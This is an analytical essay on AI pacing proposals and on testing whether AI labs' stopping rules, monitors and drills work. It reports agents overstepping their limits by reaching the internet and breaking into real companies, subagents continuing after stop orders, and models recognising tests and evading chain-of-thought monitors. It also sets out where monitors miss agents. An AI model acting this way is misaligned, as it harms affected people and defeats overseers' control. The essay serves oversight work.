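The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median delay of only two to three days, and thinks the model slightly underestimates it. At three days, Anthropic gives up two weeks of pretraining for each day of delay. The estimate is probably so low because research continues during the pause, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in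 November.

The 14-day wait does better because it slows the use of AI to improve AI, and would apply again to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. A rival proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), suggests a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies may use to make models more capable, and illustrates it with a company that uses 64%.

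| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
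| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

The rows measure delays to different events, so they support only a rough ranking. They also come from the same group or its model, so any error in that model could affect them all. Lifland stresses that the waiting-period figures are medians of wide distributions. Still, the gap between a few days and a year is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

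In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that the current proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher and considers the 14-day offer almost unworthy of comment. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days.

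### What a company can do with the time

A delay can also make the next model safer, which the forecasts above do not measure. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety instead of capabilities, that adds up to nearly 12 years of work for one person. Some security jobs, such as isolating a cluster or removing shared services, are also much easier when the machines are not in the middle of a large run.

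The summer pauses led to concrete changes, such as OpenAI's stronger isolation of its workloads and Anthropic's automatic block in riskier training. These changes would be useful even if the pauses had not delayed any capability. It is harder to show that the pauses made the models behave better. OpenAI credits Astra's good results to several long-running lines of alignment work, so the two-week pause explains at most a small part of them.

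Anthropic's experience in the spring is a reason not to expect too much from a pause. The company spent a month cleaning up its training environments and moved many people to security, but overlooked the outside evaluations in which its models were breaking into real companies. A pause improves only the areas people choose to examine, so before ending one, the organisation should ask people outside the repair effort what it has left out.

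### Competition

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each gains by continuing regardless of what the others do.

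RogerDearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, makes the case against stopping alone with some illustrative numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60% when somebody else does, a unilateral stop is a bad bet. That is sound for an indefinite stop, which would surely hand over the lead. A short pause is different. Suppose it raised the chance of a good outcome under Anthropic from 80% to 85%, but carried a 10% risk of losing the lead. The overall chance would be

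0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5%

So the pause would be worthwhile, and would stay worthwhile until the risk of losing the lead reached 20%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so anyone who opposes a particular pause on grounds of competition has to show that it would lose the lead. By Amodei's own account of the gaps, a six-week pause might or might not do so.

A pause by the leader may also slow its competitors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This weakens the objection that slowing down simply lets China win, but does not remove it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

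### Whether the pauses are publicity

Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) notes that Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and now need its computers for their later training stages, in which case the gap would have occurred anyway. Another commenter replied that such a public false claim would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

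The suspicion is reasonable because outsiders cannot see the original schedule. But moving more than 100 technical staff is expensive if the purpose is only to look careful. The summer pauses fit the charge less well. Anthropic announced its pause in risky training only when most of that training had resumed, and OpenAI published its main account after its two weeks were over. A company looking for praise would have made more of them at the time. (Both were, of course, also dealing with incidents that had already damaged their reputations, so they had reason to describe their repairs.)

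In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a real short-term disadvantage, but adds that circumstances outsiders cannot see sometimes leave it little choice. Its motive matters less if somebody can check the facts. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, who could confirm when the run was due and what its computers did instead. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. If Anthropic had published such figures for October and December, anyone could have seen whether the delay changed how it used its computing power.

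### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Concerned about automated AI research, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement later passed 1,300 signatories, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders.

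The statement does not ask anyone to stop or pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* describes it as a request to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace now. Fortune (2026) finds the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped gather signatures from people who disagree about how dangerous the next models will be, but it leaves governments without a trigger to adopt.

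In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies themselves to coordinate, because they thought nothing else was likely to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

The US government can already interrupt access to a model. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings. Those measures restricted who could use finished models, so they would not have slowed a company that was using its newest model internally to build the next one.

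### The Institute for Progress's response

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the reasoning behind the statement and proposed 23 preparatory measures. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research, but was less sure that automation would speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic's own tests showed abilities growing faster with its Mythos models, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August. By September, Amodei was citing drastically faster progress since the summer as a reason to slow down.

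IFP defines pacing as a conditional rule. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research and into safety work or spreading existing AI. AI might still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

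Most of the 23 measures would make such a rule possible later. They include:

- public information from companies about how far they have automated research
- at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body
- a consortium to develop ways of verifying what data centres are doing, and one data centre built to be fully verifiable
- guidelines worked out with China for managing rapid growth in capabilities

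IFP does not ask for a slowdown now, and it leaves the thresholds for others to set. It opposes a broad ban on new data centres, which it fears frightened politicians might otherwise adopt. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage. Those controls could make China less willing to agree on guidelines, so the two aims may conflict.

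The AI Futures Project would reverse IFP's order. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. IFP's plan sacrifices less if the danger is small. It becomes risky if the danger grows faster than the verification tools, because AI would reach the government's thresholds before the government could verify that anyone was obeying them. Verification tools are useful under both plans and take the longest to build, so it makes sense to start with them.

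## Testing whether the stopping rule works

Companies paused several programmes in the summer of 2026 because alarms had come too late or nobody had acted on them. An organisation can find such weaknesses with less disruption by testing its stopping rule before anything goes wrong.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | Runs that continued, as a share of those the rule should have stopped | Leaving out runs that no monitor covered |
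| False stops | Harmless runs stopped, as a share of all harmless runs | Mixing rates per run with rates per action |
| Time from trigger to halt | From the triggering event until the last subagent stops | Starting at the alert |
| Harm before the halt | Everything the agent took, changed or revealed in that time | Counting only harm to the organisation itself |
| Correct restarts | Restarts that met the written condition and led to no repeat, as a share of all restarts | Counting every quiet restart as correct |

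The measured delay depends heavily on when timing starts. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stopped runs, but more than 11 days had passed since the agents reached the public internet.

It also helps to time each stage between the behaviour and the halt separately. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At one action every 30 seconds, that would be 300 more actions. A better detector could have saved at most 15 minutes, so most of the room for improvement is between the review and the halt.

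### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, engineers feed the saved records of an old incident to the current monitor, one action at a time, to see whether and how early it would have raised an alarm. Replays are safe, take few resources, and use real misconduct rather than invented examples.

Engineers usually improve a monitor by studying the latest incident, so catching that incident in a replay is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new one. OpenAI's finding that its present monitor would have caught the July attack a day early has this weakness. A fairer test replays incidents that nobody consulted when building the monitor. For example, a team could tune its monitor on the message boards at OpenAI and then test it on the Claude break-ins.

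The test also needs runs that the monitor should not stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A monitor that stopped all 43 runs would catch those nine, but it would be impractical because it would also stop the other 34.

Serious incidents are scarce, which limits how much any replay can prove. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts after missing its fourth break-in. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that missed half of all such incidents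 would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4), and its designers already knew what the four looked like.

A replay also cannot test how people respond to the alarm. Replaying the events of 27 June would confirm that an alert reaches the on-call staff, but an alert reached them at the time and the run continued.

### Planting signals in live runs

A planted signal is a harmless imitation of a trigger, such as a password that opens nothing and raises an alarm when used, or a fake log entry about an attempt to reach a forbidden server. The tester puts it into a working run and sees who receives an alert. This checks the connections that a replay skips, including whether the monitor covers that run and whether the alert identifies which run to stop.

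Monitoring can leave out many of an organisation's runs. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, gives METR's estimate that OpenAI's system was set up to monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs it covers, and dangerous runs are equally common among those it doesn't cover. At 75% coverage it would catch 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%, of all dangerous runs. At 94% coverage it would catch about 89%. A replay would give 95% in both cases. Testers should pick runs at random from all those in the organisation, not just the monitored ones.

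A good result in a test with planted signals mostly shows that the alarm reaches the right person. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would recognise real misconduct, because an agent may do something the tester never imagined. If the test transcripts enter training data, later models may learn to spot planted signals, so testers should keep the transcripts out of training. Staff who have seen many tests may also assume that the next real alert is another one, so testers should require them to finish the whole response before anyone tells them it was a test.

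### Drills that stop valuable work

Suppose the chemistry group's on-call engineer gets an alert at 02:00 that the agent has entered another machine. The alert is a drill, but neither the engineer nor the head of the group knows that. The engineer has to pause the real run, cut its network access and telephone the head, who wants the results by morning.

The drill must stop a real run that someone needs. A drill that uses a dummy job, or only asks the engineer to explain what they would have done, tests the telephone list and the written procedure but not the engineer's authority to stop a run. People hesitate to stop a run because doing so destroys a colleague's work and may anger a manager, and neither would happen in such a drill. The staff on 27 June would have passed a drill that checked only whether they answered the alert and traced it to the right evaluation.

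If a brief pause costs $1,000 and a halt costs $50,000, as in the earlier examples, 60 drills would cost $60,000 if they were all pauses and $3 million if they were all halts. A sensible programme would mostly use pauses and halt a few runs that the team would be sorry to lose. Each drill should also check that every subagent stopped, since some models in the halt experiments carried on after being told to stop.

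Some drills should test the decision to restart. The research team could present a plausible repair that leaves the cause unexplained, and the testers would check whether the approver rejects it. In other drills, the alert should have a harmless cause, so that staff also practise releasing a run promptly.

Even a costly drill leaves some doubt about whether the stopping rule works. An engineer who pauses a $1,000 job at night may still hesitate to pause a training run worth millions in the week before a release. Senior managers usually know about the most expensive drills because they have to approve them, so those drills cannot show whether the managers would overrule a real stop.

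### How little a clean record proves

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent drills is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a miss | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a large number of drills, n, produces no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 60 drills, that limit is about 5%, and a single miss would raise it to nearly 8%.

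The formula assumes that the drills are independent, but repeats of the same kind of drill are not. If a monitor detects a planted password on Monday, it will almost certainly detect the same one on Tuesday, so the second success adds very little evidence. Staff also learn to recognise familiar drills.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of drills. With m repeats of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between the results of repeats (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), the effective number is

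n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 60 drills consist of six scenarios repeated ten times each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of drills is 60 ÷ 5.5, or about 11, and the highest compatible miss rate rises from 5% to about 24%. If repeats always agreed, the effective number would be six and the highest compatible miss rate would be 39%. New scenarios, shifts, teams and models are therefore more informative than extra repeats.

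At one drill a week, 300 drills would take nearly six years, and the models would change many times in that period. Testing the software and the staff separately is more practical, because software can process 300 varied signals in a night. If all 300 signals produced an alert and staff stopped the run in each of 60 drills, the upper limits on the failure rates would be 1% for the software and 5% for the staff, each with 95% confidence. Together, the limit would be about 6%, with at least 90% confidence. These limits apply only to the kinds of signals and drills that the testers thought to include.

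### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have less reason than employees to accept a convenient answer. In its section on misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developer intends), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives eight claims to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment existed, a catastrophe would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

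In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training, because they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and to safeguards, partly because examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited capability was therefore the most dependable of the three reasons, but it disappears as models improve.

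Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a method gives a result of "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. A "low risk" result then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.6 (95 ÷ 60). A stopping rule can have the same problem, because a rule that works and one that doesn't will have identical records if no run has been dangerous enough to need stopping.

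In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. The report relied partly on a small survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, for Anthropic's models as of 15 July, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. A disagreement about that threshold matters for stopping because it is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

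Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning equity in the company. METR had extensive non-public data for the November review, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

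Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but it applies less to a stopping drill, where a reviewer can check when the trigger occurred, when the run halted and who gave the order. A review of documents alone cannot establish whether an engineer would dare to stop a valuable run. Outside reviewers would therefore contribute most by choosing the drills, keeping the list of planted signals and publishing every miss.

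### When a model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass any number of tests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model is also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Its scores on most alignment tests were similar to its predecessor's, but Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. The scores alone can't support that conclusion, but they are certainly weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises more of the tests.

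Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. The true share could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that the model behaved differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it classifies as real and in none of those it correctly identifies as tests.

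| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour rate in tests | Chance of a clean record in 60 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.2% |
| 41% | 5.9% | 3% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 74% |

In the last row, the clean record would suggest a miss rate of at most 5%, but the true rate in real work is 10%. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise most of them as tests too.

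XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains why newer models behaved better in AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident. A similar question applies to GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh the results alongside its findings on test awareness.

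An agent's awareness that it is being tested weakens some tests more than others. It cannot affect a replay of saved records, because the agent has already acted, or a false log entry that only the monitor receives. However, an agent may recognise a decoy password in its own workspace. Awareness most weakens tests of whether an agent stops or reports by itself, so an organisation should give these tests the least weight and compare their results with a sample of the agent's ordinary work.

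### Comparison with nuclear power

A licensed operator at an American nuclear plant has the authority to shut down the reactor when safety is in doubt, without waiting for a manager's approval. Crews practise in full-scale simulators and take operating tests every year. Federal inspectors evaluate an emergency exercise at each site every two years.

None of these drills stops a real reactor, so by themselves they do not test whether operators will accept the cost of a shutdown. Real shutdowns test this, and American plants have dozens of unplanned ones a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour loses nearly $1 million in revenue for each day offline. Most AI research organisations have no comparable history of expensive stops, so costly drills are more important for them.

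An incident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey is a good reason to examine even successful stops. On 25 February 1983, the automatic system failed to shut down the reactor, and an operator did it by hand less than a minute later. Investigators discovered that the same equipment had failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at about the time the automatic system should have, and the plant restarted. Regulators afterwards required plants to have a procedure to review unplanned shutdowns before restarting. A laboratory can do the same by checking, after every halt, which part of the rule stopped the run.

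The comparison with nuclear reactors fails in several respects. Unlike a reactor, a research agent may behave better when it is being watched. Engineers also know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous in a reactor, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of danger in a research agent. Finally, a nuclear operator has a government licence and a regulator that can close the plant, while an AI company usually writes its own stopping rule and employs everyone who enforces it.

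Nuclear plants also change slowly and may run the same reactor for decades, so last year's tests are good evidence about this year. An AI laboratory may replace its agents within months, and after each replacement it has to start collecting results again for every test that depends on how the agent behaves.
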